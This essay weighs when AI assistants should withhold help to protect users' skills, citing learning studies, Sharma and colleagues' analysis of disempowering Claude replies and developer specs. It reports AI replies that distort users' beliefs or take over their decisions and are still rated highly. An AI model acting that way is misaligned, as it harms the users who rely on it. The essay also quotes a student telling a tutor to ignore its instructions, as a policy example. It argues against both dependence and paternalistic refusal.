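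The comparison between calculators and AI works best when a student sets up a physics problem herself and asks a chatbot to do one integral, and works badly when she pastes in the whole problem and lets the chatbot decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues treat the idea that this difference makes generative AI more harmful as a hypothesis with limited support, which seems right. The calculator studies also took place in classrooms, where a teacher can decide when students use calculators. They are decent evidence that schools can adapt to a powerful tool, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a student uses one alone.

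Adults also have some right to choose which skills they practise. A shopkeeper who spends an hour learning spreadsheet formulas has an hour less for her shop, and she is better placed than an AI assistant to decide which matters more.

Holding back help can also hurt people who never agreed to it. If AI helps a doctor find more growths, each procedure she does without it for practice puts a patient at slightly higher risk of a missed growth.

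### The case for restraint

People may not notice that they are losing skill, because the gains come first. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes research that tracked students before and after they started using AI. Six months after they started, their homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had dropped by 20%. The full decline in entrance exam scores, 18% to 24%, took about two years to appear.

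The students chose when to start using AI, so the comparison assumes that early users would otherwise have developed like the rest. If the figures are roughly right, a student gets better marks and saves 19 minutes on each assignment long before she sits the entrance exam. She might notice her monthly exam results getting worse and blame harder material.

Noticing doesn't always help. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani, 2025) describes the chess trial behind the earlier finding that students with help on demand did worse later without it. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*, more than 200 students from chess clubs trained for three months. All received automatic tips at important moments, and one randomly chosen group could also press a button for help at any time, including the best next move.

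Chess students who could ask an AI for the best move did so sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking once every three or four moves. They improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who got only automatic tips, and a gap remained weeks later. In interviews, they acknowledged that heavy use of the button would make them learn less. As one put it, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Strong players also asked too often. Students who played chess for its own sake were somewhat better at holding back, but they still relied on the AI too much.

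The trial is good evidence against letting learners decide how much help they get. It doesn't show that AI harmed them compared with ordinary practice, since both groups had AI. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting the number of requests. Both ideas are sensible, but the trial didn't test them. It compared only automatic tips with and without the help button.

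In Caosun and Aral's model, the option to use AI can't hurt a worker who is free to ignore it, so a worker who controls her own AI use can't fall into the augmentation trap. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) reaches a different result by assuming that self-control takes effort.

A hypothetical junior researcher gets a total benefit of 10 from working through a problem by hand, including what she learns, and 8 from letting AI do it. If the effort of resisting the AI reduces her benefit by 1, she resists and is left with 9. If it would reduce her benefit by 3, she gives in and gets 8. Either way, she would have been better off without access to AI, even though in the first case she never used it. But Fudenberg and Levine also find that AI can increase the skill people acquire, so temptation alone doesn't determine whether an assistant should hold back help.

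None of this justifies overruling an adult who accepts the loss of skill and is the only person it affects. The argument for holding back help is much stronger when other people rely on her. A patient cannot know how well her doctor reads a scan unaided, and an organisation that has let its human checkers get out of practice may miss most errors when its automated checker fails. Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "double-check" for mistakes. They want developers and employers to take responsibility for preserving skill as well.

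### Why user ratings are a poor guide

Training an assistant on user ratings is risky because people don't necessarily rate it by what it does for them in the long run. In the experiment on friction by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Ellis and colleagues loosened the threshold on their coding assistant because people in a pilot study tended to prefer a looser one.

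The largest body of evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for her, or take over decisions that should reflect her own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

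The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations flagged for potential harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, but it was still above average when they had come to believe something false and acted on it. Ratings dropped when people could see the damage, and someone whose skill is fading over two years can't see that in the conversation she is rating.

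That last step is an inference, because the study didn't measure skill. Sharma and colleagues say that deskilling isn't always disempowering. Their closest example of deskilling is a group of users who had Claude script their romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged and came straight back for the next line, without learning to write their own. The study also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more restrained reply. People who like handing over decisions may simply give more thumbs-up ratings in general.

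Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. So training with this model would neither strongly encourage such replies nor do much to prevent them.

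Some users like restraint. The chess students with the button reported less engagement, and one said, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." In *HelpCoach* (2026), a study of a tool that guides how learners ask AI for help, several participants were glad to avoid "being spoonfed answers". One said that with ChatGPT they would just have pasted in the code. But on questionnaires about how they managed their own learning, HelpCoach users didn't change significantly more than the comparison group. Their praise, like a thumbs up for a finished answer, doesn't prove that they learned.

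### What developers say and ship

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, starts from the user's freedom to choose. It considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should act differently if they have said they want to improve their own skills, or if it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. Anthropic also warns against paternalism and writes that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

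An assistant should judge a request by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, but a model rarely sees that reflection. The chess students said in interviews that they would not endorse their own requests for help, but at the board the AI received only a click. Claude may likewise see only a request for finished code, from a person who would no longer endorse it if asked next month.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies more on who gave which instruction. OpenAI tells its models to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. The models should assume that people have a weak preference for "self-actualization", but this must never override an instruction. If a request seems to go against a user's interests, a model may politely push back, but must then respect the user's decision.

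One of OpenAI's examples resembles the Turkish trial. A developer has set up an algebra tutor for a 14- or 15-year-old and told it to give hints, never the solution. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, partly because it values human autonomy. So the restraint comes from the developer, who set up the tutor for a purpose.

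Anthropic similarly tells Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that build on it. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match its document.

The companies also offer study or learning modes, which guide students towards an answer, but students have to switch them on. This works better for students who have already decided to struggle a little than for those who would just ask for the answer. The chess students could also choose how much help to ask for, and they asked for too much.

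### Who should decide?

For a school student's coursework, the school should usually decide when an assistant holds back help. Homework is meant to build skills she can use afterwards, and her teacher knows what comes next in the course. A school can give her a tutor with a fixed rule against full solutions, but she can easily use an ordinary chatbot instead, so the school also needs supervised exams that discourage copying. Withholding solutions doesn't by itself teach her anything. The hint-giving tutor in Turkey prevented a loss in learning but didn't produce a gain, and a student who is completely lost may need to see a worked solution.

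An adult learner can decide for herself whether an assistant should hold back help, preferably before she is stuck. An assistant could let her choose hints instead of full answers for a whole term and require a day's notice to switch back. The delay would hold her to her plan for an evening but leave her free to change her mind. Nobody seems to have tested such a lock, and it would be easy to try.

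Suppose a hobbyist wants a script to rename 4,000 holiday photos by date. She should decide how much help she gets, and the assistant should write the script. She may never need another one, nobody else depends on her programming, and answering with guided questions would waste her evening. The assistant could add no more than a one-sentence offer to explain the code. The answer changes if she says she is trying to learn Python. It also changes if her running club starts using her scripts to store members' medical details, because then somebody has to be able to check the scripts.

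A hospital doctor can't settle the question alone, since her patients bear the risk whichever way she chooses. In an invented example, she does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and finds growths in 30% of patients with AI and 27% without. If she does 100 of them without AI to stay in practice, she overlooks growths in about three patients. If she never practises, her unaided rate drops to 22%, which matters when the AI is out of action. With the AI down 2% of the time, the lost skill costs about one patient a year, so practising on patients does more harm than good. The two sides balance at 6%. (The calculation leaves out wrong answers by the AI that a sharper doctor might correct.)

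A doctor can practise without putting her patients at risk. She could examine recordings without AI, as pilots train in simulators. A radiologist could write down her own reading before she sees the AI's, so that the patient benefits from both. It would be hard to defend an AI that detected a growth in a real patient and didn't report it, just to give the doctor practice.

Her hospital is the natural place to organise this, but it has little reason to pay for it. Singh and colleagues point out that workers keep their skills when they change jobs, so part of the return goes to the worker or her next employer. A professional body or regulator could set the same minimum for every hospital, so that none could save money by letting its doctors' skills decline.

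Singh and colleagues list measures already available to institutions, including settings without AI, staged access, and a minimum number of unaided cases before someone may use the tool. Outside medicine, the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. The minimum number of cases makes most sense for a trainee, who works under supervision and is still learning the skill. For a doctor with 27 years' experience, a regular test on recorded cases would show whether she needs practice without AI at all.
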